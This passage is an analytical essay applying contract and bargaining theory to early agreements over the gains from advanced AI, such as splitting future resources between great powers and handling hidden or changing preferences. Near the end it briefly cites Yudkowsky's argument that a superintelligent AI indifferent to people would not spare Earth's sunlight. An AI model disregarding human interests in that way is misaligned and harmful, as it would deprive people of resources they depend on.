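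In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes how such gaps affect people's behaviour before anything unforeseen happens. In his example, a power plant locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. The contract calls for pure coal but doesn't list the possible impurities, because there are too many. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine's owner may be within their rights to supply it. The plant has no other mine nearby, so the owner can charge a great deal to switch to low-ash coal, which Hart calls hold-up. Plant owners who fear this kind of problem, even if they don't foresee the trouble with ash, may build halfway between several mines instead, although transport then costs more.

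Countries without advanced AI of their own could face a similar choice. A foreign company might promise their hospitals cheap access to its systems, but no contract could list every feature that might later matter. A cautious government might therefore keep a worse system that it controls.

The plant could avoid hold-up by buying the mine. But the mine's manager, now an employee, would need permission to try new ideas and might have to share the profits from them, so she would have less reason to come up with any. Hart and John Moore extended this reasoning to joint ownership and to larger groups of people and assets. In each case, giving one party control takes it from another, and the best arrangement depends on whose effort matters most.

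Parties can also agree in advance on when control will change hands. Hart describes a study by Kaplan and Strömberg of venture capital contracts, in which investors often gain control of a start-up's board if its earnings or net worth fall below a stated level. If the firm does very well, the investors give up most of their control. The parties need to agree on a measure and a threshold, but they don't have to foresee which decisions the company will face when the threshold is crossed. An AI agreement could similarly give a joint body the right to decide about unlisted resources once any party held more than a certain share of the world's computing capacity.

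Under this approach, the parties bargain over who will decide and by what voting rule, which may be easier to settle now. The approach also assumes that someone enforces ownership rights. Courts can make a printer hand over a press, but between great powers, whoever physically controls a resource may end up with the residual rights regardless of the treaty. Some treaties have at least scheduled a later decision. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty, for example, provided for a review after 30 years.

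### Whether it is enough to foresee the payoffs

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that the inability to describe future events may matter much less than it seems. The parties ultimately care about their payoffs, so they can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later. For example, the contract could require B to supply A with a discovery at a price of 55 if it turns out to be worth 80 to A and to cost B 30, without describing the discovery. If the parties can put probabilities on their possible payoffs, then under fairly broad conditions they can do as well as if they could have described everything in advance.

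A would like to pretend that the discovery is worth only 50 to it, when it is really worth 80. Maskin's solution is to let B challenge A's claim. If B does, A must pay B a fine and then choose between buying the discovery for 65 and going without it. If the discovery were really worth only 50 to A, A would go without. Since it is worth 80, A gains 15 by buying, which exposes the lie. If A goes without, the challenge has failed and B pays a fine twice as large. So B has reason to challenge only when A is lying, which gives A reason to tell the truth, and in theory nobody ever pays a fine.

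Whether A or an outsider receives the fine for a failed challenge, there is a problem. If A received it, A would have a reason to make even a justified challenge fail. If an outsider received it, A and B would rather renegotiate at the last moment and keep the money. Maskin proposes replacing the fixed fine with a coin toss, in which B either pays A a large sum or receives the same sum from A. A risk-averse B would want to avoid the toss, but A gains nothing from it on average.

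Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model in which contracts really are incomplete. Hart later explained that the result requires both parties to be indifferent to risk, unable to bring in outsiders and always able to renegotiate. He was not very comfortable with these assumptions. He gave more weight to the fact that, eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's article, he knew of nobody who had used such a mechanism. He concluded that people are not fully rational. Maskin notes that more familiar arrangements, such as auctions and options, often follow similar logic.

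Laboratory experiments also give some reason for doubt. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2018), Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested the design by Moore and Repullo that inspired Maskin's. It failed to produce honest reports in a substantial number of cases, even when buyers and sellers both knew exactly what the good was worth. In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021), Fehr, Powell and Wilkening found that large fines led people to retaliate against those who had legitimately challenged them. They designed a mechanism that accounted for this retaliation, and it achieved high rates of honesty.

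For AI, Maskin and Tirole's reply helps most when an agreement's terms are very simple. In the two-power model with even odds, each power would accept as little as 1% of a total of 10,000 units, or 0.1% of a million. In either case, an even split is much better for both powers than the race, so they don't need to know the total or what it consists of, only roughly how much worse losing would be than getting half.

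More detailed terms would require much better forecasts. Maskin concedes that it may be too much to expect people to forecast their payoffs even in ordinary business, and forecasting is harder still for someone who cannot imagine what they would do with a star system. The theorem also assumes that both parties learn the true state afterwards, but governments hide what their technology can do. Finally, the fines must outweigh the gains from lying, and nobody can collect them if one side has a decisive strategic advantage.

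A promise of half of everything would not require a list of resources, but the parties would still have to measure what half is. They could use prices as the measure if people could buy and sell the resources.

### Auctions, equal handouts and resources nobody may sell

Nobody knows whether future resources will have prices, because the rules for owning them don't exist yet. Forethought compares three possibilities, in which governments auction the resources, hand them out or forbid their sale.

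Forethought's precedent for auctions is the radio spectrum. In the early twentieth century nobody could legally own part of it, and when someone first seriously proposed auctioning it, people treated the idea as a joke. According to Forethought, the first US spectrum auction nevertheless raised more than $600 million, later ones raised tens of billions, and companies now routinely buy and sell the licences. Before anyone knew whether there would be auctions, a new phone company could in principle have bet with an established one that they would happen. If they did, the newcomer would have won money just when it needed to buy licences. Forethought doesn't know whether anyone ever made such a bet.

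The precedent shows that something without owners can become ordinary property, and that parties can write terms about that change. It is less helpful on who has the right to sell. The US government already controlled broadcasting on its territory, and officials could describe each licence as a band of frequencies in a particular area. No government has comparable authority over the stars, and whoever auctioned them would presumably collect the money.

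The choice of allocation rule could also matter more than any deal made under it. Suppose a rich person has $1 million, a poorer one has $10,000, and there are 101 stars to divide between them. If both spend everything in an auction, the rich person gets 100 stars and the poorer one gets 1. If the government divides the stars equally, each gets 50.5.

If the two rules are equally likely, these people could insure each other. The rich person promises the poorer one 20 stars if there is an auction, and the poorer one promises the rich person 20 if there is a handout. The rich person would then have 80 stars after an auction or 70.5 after a handout, and the poorer one would have 21 or 30.5. Each person's average stays the same, and both face much less risk.

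The rich person can guarantee this promise by putting $200,000 in escrow, enough to buy 20 stars at the auction. The poorer person would have to promise stars that are not yet property, and the only collateral they could offer is savings worth one star. Without an enforceable promise from the poorer person, the rich person has little reason to sign. The people with most to gain from insurance against an auction may therefore be unable to buy it.

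Most common-law courts would not enforce the poorer person's promise, because transferring a right normally requires having one. Until a government commits itself to a handout, a citizen has only a hope of receiving something. After that, the citizen would have a right to transfer, but Forethought notes that the law would still restrict people's freedom to sign away guaranteed future income, to protect them from their own bad decisions. By then the parties would also know which rule had won, leaving nothing to insure. Forethought concludes that such deals are probably unenforceable today but unlikely to be illegal. A legislature could change the law, so this gap is easier to close than most.

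There are good reasons to prevent people from selling their star certificates immediately. Forethought recounts that in the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, and they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. An equal handout of star certificates could have the same result if people could sell them immediately.

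One safeguard would be a clause that cancelled a deal if an agreed future AI model judged that the parties had been unwise to sign it. Courts already release people from contracts on grounds such as duress or mistake, but poor judgement alone isn't normally enough. The clause would have to distinguish bad reasoning from bad luck, since whoever lost would have an incentive to blame bad reasoning. If it cancelled deals too easily, nobody could rely on them as insurance.

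Governments might also ban the sale of the resources or have a public body manage them for everyone. People could not then make deals to acquire more of them and would have to trade influence over their use instead. Most democracies forbid selling votes, but Forethought notes that swapping them is effectively legal in the US and that legislators do it all the time. It guesses that the law would also allow swaps that depend on an uncertain event. For example, two groups could each promise to support the other's plan for a shared resource in the circumstances the other cares about most. Both groups would need to know what they wanted in those circumstances, and neither could enforce the promise against a voter who had changed their mind.

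## Preferences that are hidden, unformed or likely to change

Most bargains over AI's benefits, including vote swaps over a shared resource, require each party to know what it will want when the time comes. That knowledge can be hidden or missing for several reasons. A government may know how much risk it would accept but conceal this from its rival, though a well-designed negotiation might draw it out. Its preferences may be incomplete, so that it can't compare a guaranteed 20% of future resources with an even chance of 60%. It may have no preference yet for a negotiation to draw out, because the options include ways of living that nobody has experienced. Or it may know what it wants today but want something else in 30 years.

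### How the surplus changes with attitudes to risk

Forethought's calculation for the US and China assumes that both powers have logarithmic utility, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 out of 10,000 units at even odds. Suppose instead that China has linear utility and values twice as many units exactly twice as much. It then values the race at its average, which is half of 10,000 plus half of 1, or 5,000.5 units. The US still values it at 100. The surplus is:

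10,000 − 5,000.5 − 100 = 4,899.5 units

If both powers have linear utility, together they need 10,001 units but have only 10,000 to divide, so no deal is possible. Square-root utility, which is less risk-averse than logarithmic utility, gives results between the linear and logarithmic cases.

| Utility of the two powers | Certainty equivalents | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Both logarithmic | 100 and 100 | 9,800 |
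| One logarithmic, one square-root | 100 and 2,550 | 7,350 |
| Both square-root | 2,550 and 2,550 | 4,900 |
| One logarithmic, one linear | 100 and 5,000.5 | 4,900 |
| One square-root, one linear | 2,550 and 5,000.5 | 2,449 |
| Both linear | 5,000.5 and 5,000.5 | None |

With the same resources and odds, an early agreement could be worth almost everything or nothing, and nobody has established which row describes real powers. A population that mainly wants safe and comfortable lives may be even more cautious than the logarithmic case. A leadership that wants to spread its way of life to as many stars as possible may value resources almost linearly, and it would be gambling with other people's shares as well as its own.

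Two linear powers could still have reasons other than insurance to agree. If racing destroyed a tenth of the prize, they would need only 9,001 units between them, leaving a surplus of 999.

### When each side hides what it wants

Each power has a reason to seem more willing to take risks than it is. Under Nash's solution, two powers with logarithmic utility and even odds of winning the race get 5,000 units each. If the US convinces China that its own utility is linear, the same solution gives the US about 8,620 units and China 1,380. If both bluff this way and neither backs down, there seems to be nothing to gain from a deal, and they race. If each believes the other's claim, a power with logarithmic utility gains on average by bluffing as long as it thinks the chance that its rival is also bluffing is less than about 17%.

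Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that some bargaining problems of this kind have no complete solution. In their model, a seller owns a single object that a buyer may want. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the range and the odds of the other's value. The theorem has several conditions:

- The two values are independent, and any value within each person's range is possible.
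- The ranges overlap, so either person might value the object more.
- Both people are risk neutral.
- Either can refuse to take part if they expect to lose by it.
- No outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that the two people trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. To prove this, Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to rule out procedures in which both people do best by reporting their true values. That was enough because a broker could reproduce the result of any procedure by asking both people for their true values and then bargaining for each as they would have bargained for themselves.

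Getting a buyer and a seller to report their values honestly can require a subsidy. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. A broker can remove any reason to lie by charging the buyer the seller's reported value and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. If the seller's value is 40 and the buyer's is 60, the buyer pays 40, the seller receives 60, and someone else has to supply the other 20. The average shortfall is 16.7 per negotiation, as much as the whole average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no procedure that always produces a trade when the buyer values the object more, and never otherwise, can work with a smaller average subsidy.

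Without a subsidy, some deals that would benefit both sides fail. In a game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied, a buyer and a seller each name a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, the seller asks for 25 plus two thirds of her value, and the buyer offers 8.3 plus two thirds of his. If she values the object at 40 and he values it at 60, she asks for 51.7 and he offers 48.3, so they don't trade, even though both would have gained at a price of 50. They trade only if the buyer values the object by at least 25 more than the seller does.

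No other procedure does better on average in this example. This one misses 44% of the trades that would benefit both people but only 16% of the total gain, because the trades it misses are the least valuable. Maskin's system of challenges and fines avoids the problem only by assuming that both parties eventually learn the truth.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to two cautious governments with something divisible to share. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped the assumption that an extra unit of money is always worth the same to a person. They found that fully efficient trade is then possible if people's utility doesn't depend too strongly on what they alone know.

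The condition about overlapping ranges matters more here. If everyone knows that the buyer values the object more, a fixed price between the two ranges always works, and nobody has to reveal anything. In the two-power model, a split in proportion to the agreed odds of winning the race also works, and neither power has to say how cautious it is. The split guarantees each power roughly what it would get from the race on average, and any power that is more than very slightly risk averse prefers the guarantee. At even odds, each gets half. If the US has a 90% chance of winning, it gets 9,000 units and China gets 1,000.

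A fixed split fails if one power would rather race, or if the powers conceal what they know about the odds. A power that thinks it can get more than its proportional share may also reject the offer unless both have committed to treating it as take-it-or-leave-it. Still, a crude fixed offer can do fairly well. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee 2007) shows that when the seller's median value is below the buyer's median value, fixed prices lose at most half of the possible gains. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* reviews work showing that trade comes close to full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. This last result is encouraging for citizens who want to trade claims in a large market, but it doesn't apply to a bargain between two great powers.

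### When there is no preference to reveal

The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that completeness, the assumption that people can compare any two options, was perhaps the most doubtful axiom of utility theory. Without it, one can still find a utility function that gives A a higher number than B whenever a person prefers A. But a higher number no longer means the person prefers A, because they may be unable to compare the two.

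Slightly improving one option can distinguish incomplete preferences from indifference. Suppose someone can't choose between a guaranteed income and a small share of another star system, and the income then rises by $1,000 a year. If they had considered the original options equally good, they would now choose the income, so if they still can't choose, their preferences are incomplete.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and sometimes have no common scale for weighing those values. One alternative it discusses is to represent a person by an interval of utilities instead of a single number. Suppose a government can't decide whether to value resources logarithmically or linearly, and must choose between a guaranteed amount and an even chance of receiving 1 or 10,000 units. It would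 accept a guarantee of more than 5,000.5 units and refuse one of less than 100, but it couldn't rank the options if the guarantee fell between those figures.

If both powers are in this position, neither has a preference between an even split and the race. For such cases, Amartya Sen advises choosing an option that isn't worse than any other, even if none is best. Both signing and racing would meet that standard. The outcome may then depend on what happens if nobody decides, which for AI is probably the race. An arbitrator using Nash's solution couldn't settle the terms either, because the solution needs a single utility function for each power, and different choices of function give very different shares.

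Sometimes people have no preference because they don't know what the options are like. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices such as having a first child or, hypothetically, becoming a vampire. Nobody can know what these are like without going through them, and the experience may change what a person cares about. Paul argues that people therefore can't make such choices in the standard way, by imagining each outcome and judging how good it would be for them.

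Critics of this view reply that people can ask parents what parenthood is like or look at surveys of parents' satisfaction. But there is nobody to ask about some of the choices that advanced AI might bring, such as living for a thousand years or moving one's mind into a computer. Paul suggests that a person can instead decide whether they want to discover what a new life is like. Wanting to find out may be a good reason to try it, but it is hard to put a price on that desire.

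This difficulty affects some parts of a bargain more than others. A government can know that it doesn't want to be at a rival's mercy without imagining life around another star. People already understand hunger, illness and fear, so they can sensibly agree now on a minimum that would prevent these things, even if they have no idea how much sunlight they would give up for a share of a distant planet.

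### How well people foresee their own changes

Even people with clear preferences may overestimate how long they will keep them. For *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much they had changed over the past ten years and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. They compared the predictions of, for example, 30-year-olds with what 40-year-olds remembered about the same decade of life.

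Quoidbach and colleagues asked 2,717 people to rate the importance of ten basic values, such as security and success. Participants expected their values to change less over the next decade than people ten years older remembered theirs changing over the past decade. The same pattern appeared for personality among 7,519 people, and in 7,130 people's answers about their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday. For values and favourites, the gap was smaller among older people, but it didn't disappear.

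In a smaller experiment with 170 people, some participants said they would pay an average of $129 now to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay an average of $80 to see a concert in the coming week by the band they had liked most ten years earlier. On these figures, people would overpay by 61% for a chance to satisfy a current taste in the future, although the payments were hypothetical.

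The psychology writer Christian Jarrett objected in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* (2013) that the study relied on people's memories of themselves, which may exaggerate past change. Quoidbach and colleagues had made one check, comparing their results with an American survey that tested the personalities of 3,808 people twice, about ten years apart. The correlation between the survey's two sets of scores was 0.52, where a lower number means more change. Among Quoidbach and colleagues' participants, current personality had a correlation of 0.51 with remembered personality and 0.65 with predicted personality.

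This suggests that the memories were about right and the predictions were wrong. But the check compares Americans with visitors to a French television programme's website, about 80% of whom were women, and the two groups took different tests. The check also doesn't cover values, which matter most for a long agreement.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised another objection, reported by the science writer David Berreby. Suppose each of a person's five favourites has a 40% chance of changing. The person should expect two of them to change, but the best guess about each one is still that it will stay the same, so someone who gives that answer five times isn't making a mistake. This is a good objection to the study of favourites, but it applies less to a follow-up in which Quoidbach and colleagues asked 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, as a person, and found the same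 gap.

More recent work supports the finding about personality but gives some reason not to extend it to other characteristics. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. Participants thought personality changed less than nearly everything else. But in long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries, personality changed about as much as life satisfaction, health and income, and often more. Participants seemed to have this misconception only about personality, and the study didn't cover moral or political values.

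The bias may not be universal either. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* reports four studies in which British participants expected to change less than they remembered changing, while Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered. If officials differ in the same way, two great powers might disagree about how long the terms of a deal will suit them.

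All of this research concerns ordinary lives over a decade or, at most, a lifetime. An agreement about space could last for centuries, and advanced AI might greatly speed up moral and political debate. It seems reasonable to expect preferences to change more under those conditions, though no one has measured how much.

### The value of keeping options open

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies people who choose a set of options now and pick one of them later. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) gives the example of someone who isn't sure whether she will want salad or steak for dinner, so she prefers a menu with both dishes to a menu with only one. If she were certain of her tastes, she would value a menu only for its best dish and would see no benefit in adding the other.

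Kreps assumed that a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one contained within it. He gave conditions under which a person's choices among menus look exactly like those of someone who is uncertain about her future tastes and values each menu as follows:

value of a menu = average, across possible future tastes, of the value of its best option

Suppose a citizen can take her share of AI's benefits as private income or as a say over public projects. Whichever she eventually favours will be worth 10 to her, and the other will be worth nothing. If she is equally likely to favour either, choosing later is worth 10, whereas committing to one now is worth 5 on average. She should be willing to give up as much as 5 to keep the choice open.

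If she currently favours private income and thinks there is a 10% chance she will change her mind, committing now seems to be worth 9, so she will give up no more than 1 to keep her options open, even if the true chance of a change is 50%. Ahn and Sarver compare people's choices among menus with what they later pick, and describe the conditions under which someone has completely overlooked tastes she turns out to have. People who underestimate how much they will change are likely to give up their flexibility for too little.

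The case for waiting is weaker in a race for a decisive strategic advantage than in Kreps's model, where menus stay available until the person chooses. Most of the menu may disappear during the race, since the loser is left with 1 unit. Suppose a power with logarithmic utility and even odds of winning can either sign a deal for 5,000 units today or wait a year, learn more about its tastes, and then sign for a package worth as much to it as 6,250 units. Waiting is better only if the chance that someone wins the race during that year is below about 5%. A power with linear utility would always wait, because losing the chance of a deal would leave it almost no worse off on average.

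Signing early can therefore be the more flexible choice, if the deal doesn't fix too much. A power that secures half of all resources can decide later what to do with them, but one that gives up the minerals for all the sunlight has to guess what it will want. Forethought suggests that early deals could settle who owns resources without settling how they will be used. Such a deal gives up some gains from matching resources to the parties' present tastes, but the parties will have less to regret if those tastes change.

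### What Russians did with their vouchers

In October 1992, Russia began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. About 144 million people received them, according to *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians* in The Irish Times. Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 rubles, or about $32 when the scheme began, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). People could use a voucher to buy shares in their own workplace or another company, hand it to an investment fund, or sell it for cash. Few of them had ever owned shares, so they had little basis for judging what a voucher was worth.

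Forethought's account, in which most people sold almost immediately for trivial sums, is too simple. The Moscow Times' *Poll Points to Apathy on Voucher* describes a poll of 1,201 people taken shortly before the vouchers expired at the end of June 1994. Only 30% had sold their vouchers, while 28% had put them into funds, 18% had invested in companies, 12% had given them away and 12% said they would do nothing. The belief that most people sold may come partly from expectations at the launch, when as many as 80% of the people in an informal newspaper poll planned to sell, according to The Moscow Times' *Privatization Gets Off to Slow Start*.

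Those who sold did receive very little. At the time of the poll, a voucher was worth about as much as a meal at Pizza Hut. Vouchers sold for as little as 3,600 rubles in the summer of 1993 and as much as 42,000 the following March, though rapid inflation explains part of the rise. Officials had told people to hold on to their vouchers until there was something to buy, and anyone who did so and then sold at the peak would have received far more rubles.

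Many of those who kept their vouchers also did badly. *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation* reports that about 500 active funds collected 23.2% of all vouchers but owned a share of the privatised companies only about a quarter as large. The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization* reported that some unlicensed funds collapsed and their directors disappeared with the proceeds. In *Privatization in Russia*, Supyan writes that citizens formally received equal shares but had no effective way to use them. Nelson and Kuzes (1994) surveyed companies for *Evaluating the Russian Voucher Privatization Program* and concluded that the programme had met neither its fairness nor its restructuring aims.

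It isn't clear that selling was a mistake. In *Privatizing Russia*, Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) considered privatisation the country's most successful reform so far, but they were puzzled by the market's low valuation of Russian companies. They also found that managers and workers were gaining very large stakes. An outsider might reasonably have doubted that a few shares in a company run by entrenched insiders would ever pay anything. The vouchers alone also did not create the concentration of wealth that followed, since several of the largest oil and metals companies changed hands later, in the government's loans-for-shares auctions of 1995.

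The case still shows that people given equal claims on future resources may get very unequal value from them when some have better information and connections. But a ban on selling would have protected only some of the people who lost out. Many of the 28% who gave their vouchers to funds, rather than selling them for cash, also ended up with little.

### Tests and caps

Forethought suggests that only people who can demonstrate a real understanding of an early deal should be able to enter it. Ideally, the test would also favour wise and reflective people over impulsive ones. Forethought acknowledges that a standard most people accept would be difficult to find. People already disagree about what someone must understand before they can consent to euthanasia, organ donation or some kinds of surgery.

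A test could establish whether people know what a voucher entitles them to and what others have recently paid for one, but not whether they know what they will want after an experience that nobody has had. A strict test might have stopped many Russians from selling their vouchers in 1992, but it would have left them holding claims they didn't know how to use. People who could afford good advisers would also be more likely to pass.

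A cap on stakes limits people's losses without requiring anyone to judge their wisdom. If people can stake no more than 10% of their eventual claim on future resources, the figure Forethought gives as an example, they can lose no more than 10% of it. The cap has to apply to all of a person's deals together, because someone who stakes a tenth of their remaining claim every year, and always loses, will have only about 35% of the original claim after ten years.

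Caps also prevent good deals. In Forethought's example of a bet on moral theory, Ava nearly doubles her expected impact by acquiring all 50 of Ben's units in the case where a totalist theory is correct. If Ben could promise only 5 of his units, in return for 0.6 of hers, her expected impact would rise by just 9%.

Between cautious great powers, on the other hand, a small deal can achieve a large part of what a complete one would. If two powers with logarithmic utility have even odds of winning, they might agree only that the winner will leave the loser 500 of the 10,000 units. Each then has an even chance of 9,500 or 500 units, which it values as much as a certain 2,179. Without the deal, each values its prospects at 100, and an equal split would give it 5,000. Promising the loser 5% of the total therefore takes each power more than 40% of the way to the value of an equal split. The winner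 would also gain less by breaking this promise than by breaking an agreement to split equally. Powers with linear utility would gain nothing from either deal.

### Telling a mistaken choice from bad luck

If courts or AI models are to cancel unwise deals, they have to judge each deal by what the parties could have known when they signed it. Bob will wish he hadn't signed his insurance deal with Annie if the total turns out to be large, but the deal was good by his own standards because it raised his certainty equivalent.

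Suppose Bob had promised 60 units if the total was large, instead of 30, in return for the same 8 if it was small. Signing would have lowered his certainty equivalent from 31.6 units to 26.8, so it would have been a mistake, even if the total had turned out to be small and Bob had come out ahead. To judge which of the two deals was worth signing, someone would need to know the odds and Bob's attitude to risk on the day he signed.

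Nobody is obviously well placed to do this. Annie wants the deal to stand if she has won. Bob knows most about what he wanted, but he gains by claiming he misunderstood. He may also remember his earlier tastes poorly. A human judge will know who lost, which can make a reasonable gamble look foolish. A future AI model might reason better than any of them, but it would need reliable evidence about what Bob wanted when he signed.

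The parties could provide that evidence by recording their forecasts and reasons before they sign. They could also schedule a review before anyone knows the outcome, when neither can tell who would benefit from cancelling. An early review removes the temptation to blame an unlucky outcome on bad judgement, but people won't have learned much by then. Forethought hopes that cancellation could draw on wisdom that people gain later, perhaps with the help of AI, and an early review gives up much of that benefit.

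A court could also look for patterns across many sellers. If thousands sold similar claims for a tenth of what informed buyers were offering elsewhere, the court could suspect a widespread mistake without examining each seller's state of mind. In Russia, even this evidence would have been ambiguous, because the companies' prices were very low throughout the market.

A change in tastes is harder to classify. If Bob becomes less worried about risk ten years after signing, he was not mistaken about what he wanted at the time. But if good evidence showed that most people change this way, a judge could say he should have expected it. Almost any long agreement could then be challenged. A promise with a one in five chance of being cancelled just when it is due is worth about a fifth less to the person relying on it, so careful people would get worse terms because others were careless.

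Great powers have no court that could decide such a case. Unless they gave the decision to an arbiter that neither could overrule, a right to cancel would let either power leave at will, and the one that had pulled ahead would have the most reason to do so.

### Agreements that expire

The US and China could avoid arguing about mistakes by signing a temporary agreement and renegotiating when it expires. Forethought thinks this would help if each side is unsure how its values or decision-making will develop, particularly if the officials responsible don't fully understand or trust the advice they get from AI. It suggests that a review clause arguably made the Antarctic Treaty feasible, since the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be to them.

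If one power is much stronger when the talks resume, though, the new terms will favor it. Suppose two evenly matched powers sign a 20-year deal, and by its end one of them, equally likely to be either, has a 90% chance of winning a race. The Nash bargaining solution would then give the stronger power about 8,850 units and the weaker one 1,150. When signing the deal, a power with logarithmic utility would value this prospect as much as a guaranteed payoff of about 3,190 units. That is well below the 5,000 it would get from a permanent equal split, but far above the 100 at which it values an immediate race. Most of the benefit disappears if the talks fail or one power has already won by then.

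The powers could instead agree that the terms continue until both of them want a change. At least on paper, a power that had pulled ahead couldn't then use an expiry date to demand more. They might also fix each side's minimum share permanently and renegotiate only which resources make it up. Requiring both powers to agree to changes is riskiest for a power whose values change while its rival's stay the same, because the rival can refuse any amendment or demand large concessions in return for agreeing to one.

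## Whether abundance makes exact preferences unimportant

Two powers that guarantee each other a minimum share and leave the details for later still have to decide how large the minimum should be. They might worry less about the exact figure if there would soon be vastly more to share. With a thousand times today's resources, almost any reasonable division could leave everyone far better off, and nobody would need to know exactly what the others wanted. The engineer Eric Drexler made this argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), a talk about futures that nearly everyone would prefer to the present.

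### Two actors and a thousandfold gain

Suppose two actors have half a unit of resources each. If the total stays at 1 unit, one can gain only what the other loses. If the total grows by half, an equal split gives each 0.75 units. But an actor that takes 90% gets 1.35 units and leaves the other with 0.15, less than a third of what it had before, so the division still matters a lot to both.

If the total instead grows to 1,000 units, an actor that takes 90% still leaves the other actor with 100 units, 200 times what that actor started with. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, an actor gains 3.0 by taking half of the total and 3.26 by taking 90%, only about 9% more. On a linear scale, the gain from taking 90% is about 80% larger.

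Drexler adds that greed is risky, because an actor that tries to take nearly everything will meet opposition. Suppose a failed attempt leaves it with its original half unit. When the total is 1.5 units, an actor with logarithmic utility would try for 90% rather than accept half if the chance of failure was below 59%. When the total is 1,000, it would try only if that chance was below 8%.

This result depends heavily on how much an actor loses if its attempt to take a larger share fails. For an actor with logarithmic utility, moving from half of the total to 90% adds 0.26 to utility, whatever the total. If failure meant that the rival took 90% instead, the actor would accept up to a 27% chance of failure, however rich the world became. Abundance therefore discourages greed mainly when a fight could destroy the expansion itself. A nuclear war could do that, but a race that one side wins quietly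 might not slow the economy.

### Why it matters when people judge the gain

Drexler's later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, includes a caveat about this use of logarithms. In the model, an increase from $100,000 to $200,000 a year is worth as much as one from $100 million to $200 million. But most people who receive $100,000 a year would care far more about the first increase, because either $100 million or $200 million would transform their lives. How much people value a gain depends on their situation when they judge it, which a single fixed utility function leaves out.

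For an agreement signed today, the caveat helps Drexler's case, since the difference between 500 units and 900 may seem even smaller than the logarithm implies. It helps less later, because someone who has grown used to $100 million may want the second $100 million quite badly. Drexler says it is important to his argument that people face, in effect, a single decision about a very large expansion.

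A thousandfold expansion is about ten doublings. Suppose the two actors instead bargain again at each doubling and think only about that round. Each then values taking 90% about 85% more than taking half, and would accept up to a 46% chance of being left with what it already had to try for 90%. So if abundance makes people less greedy, it does so mostly when they bargain before it arrives, which is another reason to negotiate early.

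### Why a little goodwill could be enough

Bostrom and colleagues apply similar reasoning to generosity. In 2017 the world produced about $81 trillion of goods and services at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries. Paying $40,000 a year to each of the world's 7.6 billion people would have cost $304 trillion, between two and four times what the world produced.

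For the same payments to take up only 5% of output, the economy would have to be roughly 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which is about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so at that pace six doublings would take about 210 years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that once human-level AI arrives in the form of emulated human brains, the economy could double every year or even every month.

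In a much larger economy, even very weak concern for others can pay for a great deal. Suppose one person controls all of the world's output and chooses how to divide it by maximising:

log(her own consumption) + 0.001 × log(everyone else's consumption)

She will always give away about 0.1% of the total, which in 2017 would have been about $11 a year for each person. In an economy 4,000 times as large, it would be more than $40,000. If the weight were zero instead of 0.001, she would give nothing in either case.

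Bostrom and colleagues conclude that in a very rich world it may not matter much whether the richest state gives away 0.1%, 1% or 10%, provided it gives something. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small positive number. The idea could apply to more than people's incomes. For example, a planner who cares mainly about cheap meat and only slightly about animals might allow factory farming in a poor society and discourage it in a rich one.

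People may refuse to give something away even when they would lose very little by giving it. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers whether a superintelligent AI would leave the Earth its sunlight, which is a minute fraction of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault wouldn't send anyone $77 just because it is a tiny part of his wealth. Yudkowsky is discussing an AI that may not care about people at all, but a billionaire who cares a little might well refuse too, because if a billion people each asked for $77, the requests would total about 45% of the fortune. A floor for everyone avoids this particular problem, since the giver can see at once how much it would give in total.

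In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that billionaires hold about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, that yields $800 billion a year, of which billionaires give away perhaps $50 billion, or 6%. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this as weak evidence that people would not devote a much larger share of their wealth to altruism even if they were vastly richer. But billionaires reinvest most of their income, and giving may be 20% to 50% of what they spend.

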